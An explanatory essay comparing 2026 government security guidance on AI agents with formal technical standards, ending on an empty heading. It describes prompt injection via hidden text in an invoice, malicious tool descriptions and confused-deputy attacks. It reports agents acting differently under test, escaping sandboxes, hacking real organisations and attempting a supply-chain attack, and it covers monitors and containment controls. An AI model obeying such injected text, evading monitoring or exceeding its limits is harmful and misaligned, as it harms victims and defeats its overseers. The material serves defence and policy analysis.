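# Can voluntary government security guidance substitute for international technical standards on AI agents?

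## What are government guidance, technical standards and AI agents?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that plans and takes actions through tools on someone's behalf. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, screen job applicants and process payments. In 2026, public agencies in several countries published voluntary guidance on securing agents. Standards organisations, which set formal technical standards for things such as the size of a bank card or the format of a digital certificate, have only begun to write them for agents. Whether the guidance can substitute for standards depends on what each kind of document is and on what makes agents hard to secure.

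### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has access to the accounts mailbox, the accounting software and the bank's payment interface. When an invoice arrives, it opens the PDF, extracts the amount and the account number, and looks for a matching purchase order. Then it either passes the invoice to a person for approval or sends the payment itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists almost exactly this sequence among the common uses of agents.

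They describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking about each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They think tool use most clearly separates an agent from a language model on its own. Autonomy comes in degrees, so a system that asks before every payment and one that never asks can both be agents.

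The International Telecommunication Union uses a similar working definition in the terms of reference for a study group on agents, describing them as software that interprets goals and executes actions for users, often by invoking tools or other agents. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, since the Act regulates "AI systems" whatever their architecture, and an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

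A fraudulent email can do more harm through the invoice agent than through a chatbot. If an employee pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the worst likely result is a bad summary, and the employee still decides whether to act on it. The invoice agent holds credentials for the mailbox and the bank, reads email from anyone who knows the address, and can turn a mistake into a completed bank transfer before anybody has looked at it. The risk comes from combining these features in one program whose next step depends on how a language model interprets a piece of text. The features themselves are not new, since payment software has long held bank credentials and mail programs have always opened messages from strangers.

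Prompt injection exploits that dependence by hiding instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text of the email as one stream of words, with no reliable barrier between them. An invoice might therefore include a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A person would see an ordinary invoice, but the agent may update the payment details. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes phishing emails that lead a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies recommend filtering and checking everything an agent takes in, but they expect such controls to reduce the risk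 only partly.

When a filter fails, the damage depends on what the agent is able to do. Least privilege, a principle much older than language models, means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The invoice agent could read only the accounts mailbox and pay only suppliers on a list it cannot edit, and its bank credential would expire at the end of each payment run. The model might still follow the hidden line in the PDF, but the payment to the new account would fail because the account is not on the list.

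The same guidance includes an invented case in which a company does the opposite. To save trouble, the company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for them.

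Least privilege can't prevent every attack, though, because an agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay them. A dishonest supplier could pad a bill and hide a line telling the agent to skip the purchase-order check, without needing any access beyond what the task already requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors therefore say a person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, that rules out an agent that releases payments on its own, but the guidance is voluntary, so the company can still build one.

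### The kinds of document

The six agencies published government guidance, which is advice from a public agency that nobody has to follow. Their disclaimer describes the material as general in nature, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. More such guidance keeps appearing. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports on ten voluntary practices from three American agencies for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue agents.

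A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed rules or specifications for repeated use. A recognised body approves it, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It is one of several documents a company might consult when securing an AI agent that handles invoices.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | What follows if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
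| Government guidance | A public agency, sometimes with agencies of allied countries | The same agencies | No legal penalty |
| Technical report | A committee of a standards body | The standards body | Nothing, since it contains no requirements |
| Technical standard | Experts in a committee of a standards body | The members of that body | The company cannot claim conformity, and may lose a customer who asks for it |
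| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the European Commission's request | The members of that body; the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal | The company must show in some other way that it meets the law |
| Regulation | A ministry, a regulator or, in the EU, the Commission | A legislature, or a government under powers from one | The company breaks the law |

Technical reports are easy to mistake for standards because they carry the issuing body's name and numbering. Those from ISO, the largest international standards body, may contain survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. ISO describes them as documents that inform and do not specify requirements, so a vendor that advertises an agent as "compliant" with one is claiming very little.

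ISO also publishes two types of document that are not full standards. It issues a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or members cannot yet agree on a standard. It issues a Publicly Available Specification, which needs a narrower consensus, to meet an urgent market need. This lapses after six years at most unless ISO converts it into a standard. Because AI agents are a young technology, these documents may well appear sooner than a full standard.

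In European law, a harmonised standard is one that the Commission requests in support of a particular law. Once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its product meets the legal duties the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but proving compliance by other means usually takes more work and leaves more room for dispute. Nannini and colleagues examined the draft standards for the AI Act as they stood in January 2026 and found that neither the drafts nor the Act uses "agent" as a category.

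"Regulation" has two senses here. In trade law, a "technical regulation" is any document that sets mandatory rules for products. In the EU, a "Regulation" is a law that applies directly in every member state, such as the AI Act.

### What makes a document a standard

The *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) warns that people often confuse standards with technical regulations. Annex 1 of the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, distinguishes the two. It defines a standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or the ways of making them. Standards are meant for repeated use, and compliance with them is "not mandatory".

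Government guidance is voluntary, and so are technical standards, including international ones. A company that ignores both has, so far, broken no rule. According to the drafting rules of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, though a law or contract that refers to it can create an obligation.

The treaty's definition is also broader than it first looks, because it includes "guidelines" and an explanatory note extends it to documents that are not based on consensus. The treaty's code of practice for standardising bodies is also open to central government bodies. On a literal reading, advice on agents could therefore count as a standard if it came from a government agency recognised as a standardising body. However, the treaty excludes services, so it may not cover agents that vendors sell as online services.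 The ISO/IEC definition is stricter, since it requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. It is more useful for comparing standards with guidance because it takes into account how the documents are produced.

Guidance and standards differ first in process. A handful of agencies can agree on a text among themselves and release it, while an ISO committee aims for consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Under the treaty's code, a standardising body must also allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, unless urgent safety, health or environmental problems arise. Agencies also consult outsiders. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, a draft catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),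 was open for comment from 9 November to 18 December 2026, but NIST decides what goes into the final text.

A second difference is testability, which depends on how each sentence is worded. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a product or organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation, from which a user may depart. ISO and IEC allow only requirements that can be verified objectively, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. They also prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design. In their example, a standard for a table should state the load and tilt it has to withstand, rather than require four wooden legs.

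Advice on agents often fails that test. The six agencies tell organisations never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access", but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the invoice agent's access is broad. A requirement might instead read, "The agent shall not initiate a payment to an account that is absent from the approved supplier list." A tester can send the agent a hundred doctored invoices and count the payments that go to unapproved accounts. Some of the agencies' advice is exact enough to check, such as their recommendation that agents and services authenticate each other with mutual transport layer security, a protocol in which both ends of a connection prove their identity. Many standards, meanwhile, consist mostly of "should" statements. But guidance lacks a settled list of the points that a product has to pass before anyone may say that it conforms.

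Recognition depends on such a list. Conformity assessment means testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets the requirements. According to ISO, the supplier, the customer or an independent body can carry it out. Certification is written assurance from an independent body, and ISO itself does not certify products or organisations. If a standard for invoice-paying agents existed, a buyer in one country could ask a vendor in another for a certificate instead of reading the vendor's code. The agencies' guidance has no conformity assessment scheme. Trade rules and laws can also refer to a standard.

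### The organisations

An international standard is one adopted by a body open to all countries, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each member country, and writes standards for most fields of industry. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, produces their AI standards. ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and calls its standards Recommendations.

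ITU's work on agents includes pre-standardisation, which covers terms, use cases and gaps before anyone drafts a standard. The study group mentioned above, formally a "focus group", deals with digital identity and trust for people and agents. Its tasks include harmonising terminology, and one suggested project would analyse how agents should identify themselves and receive authority when they make payments. The group will send its reports, which will not be standards, to ITU's standing group on security.

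CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, began with telephone networks and now also writes cybersecurity standards. Nannini and colleagues count seventeen ETSI standards for products under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. CEN, CENELEC, ETSI, ISO, IEC and ITU are all formal standards bodies, meaning organisations recognised for approving standards by consensus.

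The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols the internet runs on, including the one that secures web pages. Its participants are individual engineers rather than national delegations. Some specifications, called de facto standards, come into wide use without approval by a formal standards body. For example, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools, and it became common among rival developers within months.

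NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It issues standards for US federal agencies, and organisations in other countries also use its publications, but it is not an international standards body. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards for AI agents and works to maintain American leadership on agents at the international standards bodies.

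Recent American documents use a different name for the technology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". NIST's draft catalogue of attacks uses "SI systems" for the same AI systems that earlier editions covered.

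## What does government guidance on agent security say?

The fullest government advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five allied agencies. One of the five, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced its release on 1 May 2026. The agencies wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build, sell or run agents. They sort the risks into five categories and recommend 108 practices, grouped by the stage of an agent's life at which each applies. Britain published interim advice in August, and three American agencies published practices for handling incidents in October.

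### Five categories of risk

The six agencies begin with privilege, meaning what an agent has permission to do. The procurement agent with access to everything has too much privilege, and so does a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings in the company when it needs only those of the person asking. Identity matters as much as privilege. Agents identify themselves with secret keys or tokens, and if several agents share one key that never changes, a thief who copies it can impersonate any of them.

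Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make before launch, such as adding an outside component without checking what it can access. Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its developers did not foresee. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require reboots. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during a test, which makes them harder to certify.

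Structural risks come from the connections among agents and tools. If one agent produces false information, the next may treat it as true and act on it. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and pick persuasively worded ones more often, so an attacker can publish a malicious tool with a familiar name and a persuasive description to make agents more likely to choose it. Accountability risks appear after something goes wrong. If several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, nobody may be able to work out which of them made the mistake. Running the same prompt again may not help, because the agents may act differently the second time.

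The risk categories overlap. The agencies' example of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs software patches and can write to files across the whole system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. This example would fit just as well under privilege, because the agent did what it was asked and the fault lay in permissions that let it delete logs for someone outside the IT team. The overlap does little harm in advice, whose readers need only recognise the danger, but a tester who had to report results by category would need clearer boundaries between them.

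### From a risk to its controls

In another hypothetical case, on design and configuration, the agencies describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without properly reviewing what the tool can do, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later takes over the tool. The agent still relies on permission decisions from start-up, so the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agent is also poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those, takes data and manipulates payments.

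Practices that would have helped appear under all four stages, though the agencies don't list remedies for each case. At the design stage, developers should separate agents with different jobs and control what passes between them. During development, they should confirm that outside components come from trusted sources and keep a list of approved tools and versions, which would have forced someone to look at the scheduling tool. At deployment, the company should isolate agents from one another so that a break-in at the support desk doesn't spread.

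During operation, a central service should recheck identity and permission for every request, which deals directly with the stale permission. Even if the attacker controlled the scheduling tool, a request to change an account would go to the central service, which would refuse it as long as someone had written a rule barring scheduling tools from accessing accounts.

An auditor could test that last control by withdrawing the tool's permission while the system is running and checking whether its next request fails. The advice to apply "strict boundaries" between agents is harder to test, because the agencies do not define "strict".

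### The practices and their limits

The agencies address the 14 design practices mainly to developers, the 34 development practices to developers and vendors, and the 23 deployment and 37 operating practices to vendors and operators. Monitoring and auditing make up the largest single group, with 14 practices. Some are record-keeping, such as logging which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. Others would be hard for most companies to carry out. For example, the agencies ask operators to detect discrepancies between what an agent says it intends and what it does.

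Much of the advice predates agents. The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing cybersecurity programmes, since an agent is software that runs on ordinary machines and networks. They refer readers to established approaches such as zero trust, in which a system verifies every request wherever it comes from. This makes the guidance easier to adopt, because a company with good access controls already follows part of it.

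The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks fits poorly with the rest of their guidance. They open by observing that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and they later recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and approval by a person. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have few high-stakes actions to approve. The agencies most likely expect many readers to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise, and want to limit the damage. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

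The authors acknowledge that the guidance is provisional. They list immature standards among the things that make agents riskier, and they write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also ask researchers to build better tests and share the results to help develop robust standards. They evidently do not see their advice as a replacement for those standards.

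Even the wording varies by country. The Australian edition defines agents as relying on an AI model, "such as an LLM" (large language model). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which came out in July, omits "such as", so its definition excludes agents built on other kinds of model. The Canadian edition also advises adopting agents "cautiously", where the Australian one has "with security in mind". Both concentrate on language-model agents, and a company looking for sensible precautions can ignore the differences, but a customer who wrote "must follow *Careful adoption*" into a contract would have to specify the edition.

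### Britain's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote the May guidance and has also published its own advice. According to Greenberg in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the agency wrote in a blog post that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand what it does, monitor it or contain it.

In July, researchers in a government-backed assessment found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions on their own that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. In the most serious, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack on an open-source project, trying to tamper with software that other people install. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no sign of real-world harm. On 4 August, the NCSC publicly warned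 about unauthorised actions and deceptive behaviour by advanced models during tests on the open internet, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.

The NCSC published its practical advice on 20 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it in detail. The NCSC tells organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs, then to work out what could go wrong with its prompts, tools and network connections. It warns against relying only on the safeguards inside the model, because an attacker or the agent itself may get around them.

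For riskier uses, the agency recommends a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can access. The sandbox should block network connections by default and allow only those the task requires. The NCSC adds that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox and escape, so it also advises keeping the agent, the supporting infrastructure and the model on separate systems where possible.

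Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. The agency asks organisations to count every key, login session and permission an agent holds as part of its "blast radius", meaning what could be harmed if something goes wrong. For the invoice agent, that would include a mailbox session somebody forgot to close. A named person should be responsible for running the agent, and staff should be able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

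The NCSC published this guidance as a stopgap. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the agency is still working towards more formal guidance, which will replace the August post. The obvious strength of interim guidance is speed, as the agency went from public warning to practical advice in sixteen days. However, organisations that build their controls around the post know that the text will change.

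### The American practices for "SI agents"

The October practices also followed a summer of incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Researchers at the companies thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

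NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices. NSA is the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems. The agencies call AI agents "SI agents", using the new federal term for AI. Their definition covers any AI system that can take in information and act on its own towards a given goal, whether or not it is cleverer than a person.

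The invoice agent would meet that definition. However, the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices especially concern models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. Companies that only use such agents may apply the practices too.

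The guidance centres on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The agencies treat an action as "instructed" even when the instruction came from an attacker. So if the invoice agent pays a fraudster because of a hidden line in a PDF, the injection is a cybersecurity matter and does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. If no attacker is involved and the agent makes an unauthorised payment because that was the quickest way to clear its queue, the payment could be a control incident. The distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model or an intruder caused a problem, but the company that lost the money may need weeks to establish which it was.

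The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
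| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; tell the public |

Under technical controls, the agencies recommend infrastructure that testers discard after one use, and limits on communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate without permission. Any network access an agent needs should pass through a monitored gateway. Organisations should look for places where an agent could leave something that outlasts the test, and for ways it could copy its own model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. When designing defences, they should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Few earlier security guides included advice to treat the software under test as a capable intruder.

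The agencies caution companies against relying only on other AI systems to monitor their agents. But Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because the tests produce more data than people can read. Companies that add human reviewers would therefore have to either hire many of them or choose a small part of the data for them to read. The agencies also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

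NSA publicised the practices with a slightly different scope. NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use SI to adopt them, although the text mainly addresses laboratories, a much smaller group. The NSA press release also describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the practices include incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. A laboratory that read only the press release might not record an escape attempt that its gateway stopped.

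The guidance is also incomplete on scoring incidents and responding to attacks against AI systems. The agencies tell each organisation to set criteria for scoring the severity of incidents, but they list incident severity scores as future work, so two laboratories could rate the same escape differently. At a workshop of more than 400 people in May, NIST proposed two streams of work, one on cyberattacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. According to NIST's account of the meeting, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency has yet to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents.

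### Who helps the victims?

Parnes (2026) objected on 3 December, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". However, the agencies do ask organisations to open a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties.

The objection still has force, because the agencies address all their guidance to the organisation whose agent caused the incident. Suppose an agent being tested at a laboratory breaks into a small software company. The company benefits from the recommended practices only if the laboratory has adopted them, notices the break-in and tells the company. A voluntary document gives the company no right to see the laboratory's logs, and the company may not know that an agent was involved or whose it was.

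CISA has separately published advice for defenders. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on defensive measures for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks. Defenders can use these measures without the laboratory's cooperation, but the measures do not establish what the laboratory owes a victim after a break-in. That would require a law or contract, or a standard cited in one.

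### Advice from Singapore and Japan

All the agencies discussed so far belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acted earlier, publishing a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework's four parts cover assessing and limiting risks before deployment, keeping people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The last part gets little attention in the Five Eyes documents, which are written mainly for developers and security teams.

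Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government-backed body, has concentrated on incidents. Its document AI-IRS assumes that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need good ways to detect them as well as prevent them. Japan AISI finds existing frameworks, such as NIST's general incident guide, inadequate for AI because they do not deal well with a system whose reasons nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control.

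The Japanese authors also worry that a company unable to tell how far a problem has spread may overreact and shut down everything, including systems that were working properly. They therefore propose judging AI systems by observability and controllability, roughly how well people can see what a system is doing and how well they can contain it. If the invoice agent scored well on both, its owner could block one supplier's payments and leave the rest running.

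According to the Japan AISI summary, AI-IRS is not a list of best practices. Its intended readers include senior managers, incident-response teams and policymakers. An organisation would have to turn the two criteria into controls, perhaps using the Five Eyes agencies' longer lists. NIST included the Japanese work among the resources for its May workshop, so there is already some exchange between the United States and Japan.

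### How the documents compare

| Document | Main readers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Governing agents and keeping people accountable |
| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators | Attacks on agents and unexpected behaviour |
| British interim advice, August 2026 | Organisations that build or run agents | Limiting the damage an agent can do |
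| American practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Agents that exceed their limits without instructions |
| Japan's AI-IRS | Organisations that deploy and operate AI systems | Detecting and containing incidents |

The Five Eyes documents agree on the basics. An agent should have little access, its own environment and a reliable off switch, and somebody should keep records of what it does. Overlapping authorship weakens this agreement as evidence of an international consensus. CISA and the NSA helped write both the May guidance and the October practices, and the NCSC helped write the May guidance before issuing its own advice. Singapore's framework is better evidence, because it comes from outside the Five Eyes and also calls for limits on risk and for human accountability.

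The documents differ on how far one AI system should supervise another. In May the six agencies recommended using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and letting several agents approve moderate-risk actions. By October the American agencies were warning laboratories against depending on AI monitors alone. An organisation can follow both, but it would have to decide for itself when a second agent is enough.

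The term "rogue agent" also varies in meaning. The six agencies use "rogue agents" for agents in a group that an attacker has compromised. Parnes uses "rogue AI agents" for the subject of the October practices, which exclude actions that an attacker instructed. A company that promised a customer to report any incident involving a rogue agent could therefore be promising to report either kind of incident.

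By a rough count, an outside auditor could check about 25 of the 108 practices in the May guidance. This count includes a practice only if two competent auditors with full access to the system would almost certainly reach the same verdict. It might rise to 40 if the mere presence of a filter, a policy or a monitoring tool were enough. Most of the clearly checkable practices concern identity, permissions and logs. For example, an auditor can try to connect an unregistered agent and see whether the system refuses it, or ask an agent to delete a log and see whether the request waits for a person to approve it. Practices about an agent's behaviour are much harder to check. The guidance tells operators to watch for "goal drift", for instance, but gives no measure of how much drift is too much.

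The October practices are similar. An auditor could give a fairly clear verdict on perhaps four of the ten recommendations under technical controls: the monitored gateway, a written policy for control incidents, a working way to stop an agent, and testing of the controls before use. Others use phrases such as "good engineering practices", and the agencies qualify two of the more exact recommendations with "where possible". An auditor could also test several points in the British advice, including a separate identity for each agent and the ability to stop an agent immediately.

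All these counts apply to an auditor to whom the company has given access. Customers and victims without that access could verify almost none of the practices. The American agencies recommend working with independent external auditors, but under voluntary guidance a company chooses its own auditors. Johnson reports that critics already fault Anthropic and OpenAI for depending too heavily on a few little-known testing organisations, and ask why the companies do not use established security firms.

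## What can a standard do that guidance cannot, and the reverse?

A thief can use a stolen password for years if it never changes, but a credential that expires after ten minutes soon becomes useless. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies therefore tell organisations to replace long-lived secrets with "ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete". Few security engineers would dispute this advice, but a bank checking whether a supplier's agent follows it needs a time limit, a test and an agreed result. Standards can provide these, and can do other things that guidance does badly or not at all. Guidance also has its own strengths.

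| Job | Government guidance | Standard that contains requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Say what a product must do | Mostly broad aims, with some exact points | Exact points that a tester can check |
| Support certification | No agreed list to certify against | Possible once somebody sets up a scheme |
| Let products from different makers work together | Only by pointing to existing specifications | Possible if it fixes formats and messages |
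| Serve as a reference in contracts | Possible, but the parties must agree what it means | A clause can cite its number and year |
| Carry weight in trade law | Not as an international standard | Yes, if the body that adopts it is open to all WTO members |
| Respond to a new kind of attack | Within weeks | Slowly, because members have to agree |
| Advise against using a product at all | Yes | Rarely |

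### Turning advice into a requirement

The agencies do not define a "job". For the agent that pays invoices, it could be one payment, a batch of two hundred or a whole working day. For privileged actions, they also recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them, but again they give no time limit. A standard might turn the advice into the following requirement, in which all the figures are illustrative.

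*A credential that allows an agent to start a payment shall stop working 15 minutes after issue or 60 seconds after the payment task ends, whichever comes first.*

The test procedure could have three steps:

1. The tester has the system issue 100 payment credentials for a test account and copies each one.
2. In 50 cases, the tester keeps the task open and tries the copy after 5 minutes and again after 16 minutes.
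3. In the other 50, the tester ends the task after 2 minutes and tries the copy 90 seconds later.

The system passes if the payment interface accepts all 50 five-minute attempts and refuses all 100 late ones. Without the five-minute attempts, a broken interface would pass by refusing everything. The tester should also work from the agent's own machine, so that the interface doesn't refuse a copy just because it comes from an unfamiliar computer.

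A pass does not prove that the system always works. If the interface wrongly accepted 3% of late attempts at random, it would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 100 in a row (0.97 to the power of 100). To rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 late attempts. Faults in this kind of software are more likely to have a specific cause, such as a server with the wrong time, than to occur at random, so a good procedure would also vary the test conditions.

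This precision has drawbacks. An agent that spends six hours reconciling accounts would have to renew its credential repeatedly under a 15-minute limit, whereas the agencies' wording suits jobs of any length. Fifteen minutes is also a compromise that a committee could take months to agree on. The requirement does not stop an attacker who takes control of the agent while its credential is still valid.

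Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four questions for deciding whether a system can enforce a rule on an agent while it runs. Can the system observe the event in time? Is the rule clear enough to automate? Can the system step in early enough without defeating the task? Can somebody reconstruct the evidence afterwards? The credential rule does well on all four, since the payment interface receives each request, compares two timestamps, rejects the request before any money moves and logs the result. The agencies' advice to watch for "goal drift" is not clear enough to automate.

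Koch and Wellbrock think that a rule of the second sort often belongs elsewhere, for example in the system's design or with a human reviewer. So some advice is vague because it concerns matters of judgement, not because it is badly written. If a standards committee insisted on putting a number on those matters, the resulting test would measure very little.

### Certificates, and standards that cannot support them

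A certifier needs requirements like the one on credentials. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) says it is difficult to determine whether anyone complies with voluntary principles on AI.

She gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard that allows certification by an outside body. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate shows that a company has the required management processes, but not that its invoice agent refuses an expired credential. An auditor can easily check that the company carried out a required risk assessment, but a fairly poor assessment could meet the requirement.

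Other international standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risks and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing the impact of AI systems, offer only guidance. They consist of recommendations, so a certifier has no requirements to check. A vendor that advertises an agent as "aligned with ISO/IEC 23894" may have done careful work, but a customer can conclude little more from that claim than from a claim of alignment with the six agencies' guidance.

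Koch and Wellbrock examined both kinds of ISO/IEC standard and NIST's AI frameworks. They found that these documents cover what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where a system should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence a company would need to replay a disputed action. They believe the drafters deliberately kept the documents high-level. A buyer can more easily check whether an agent follows the six agencies' advice to use mutual transport layer security than whether it meets most of what these standards contain, even though that advice comes from a government document.

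A buyer can learn from the label "international standard" who approved a document and how, but not whether anyone can test a product against it. To find that out, the buyer has to check whether the document contains sentences with "shall" and whether they apply to the product or to the company that makes it.

### Products that work together

Suppose the invoice agent comes from one company and the bank's payment interface from another. For the credential to expire on time, both programs must use the same part of a message for the expiry time, the same unit (seconds or milliseconds), and the same rule for handling clocks that disagree. Two companies could both follow the advice to use short-lived credentials but make different choices about these details, and their products would then fail to connect.

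The six agencies handle this by referring to existing specifications. Mutual transport layer security works between different makers' products because the IETF has specified the messages in detail. The agencies also list OAuth 2, an IETF specification for granting a program limited access to an account. Its messages can include the number of seconds a credential will last. The agent and the bank can therefore use the same expiry time, but whoever runs the system chooses whether it is 15 minutes or 15 hours.

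Compatibility does not depend on a formal standards body, however. The Model Context Protocol, for example, spread without a vote by national delegations. Of all the functions of formal standards, compatibility is the easiest for a de facto standard to provide. A government that wants agents to work together could reasonably endorse a specification that developers already use, but it would still need to check that the specification was secure.

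### Contracts and purchasing

Guidance already has some influence on purchasing. The agencies suggest that vendors and operators consult the design advice when they buy agents, and they refer buyers to CISA's minimum contents for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. The law firm Crowell & Moring went further in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), telling clients to anticipate growing compliance expectations, including US government procurement requirements, and to build "defensible records" of how they reduce risks. A company that ignored the guidance and then lost a customer's money might have to justify ignoring it, even though it had broken no rule.

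If a contract simply required a supplier to "follow the six-agency guidance", the parties would still have to agree which practices applied and who would judge compliance with the vaguer ones. A one-sentence clause could instead require certification to a standard cited by number and year.

The parties can also write their own requirement. A large bank, for example, could copy the 15-minute rule and its test into every supplier's contract. A small firm is less likely to have the engineers to draft such a rule or the bargaining power to impose it on a big vendor. In private contracts, then, a standard mainly saves the work of drafting and negotiating, which matters most to firms that can't do it themselves.

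### Six documents or one standard

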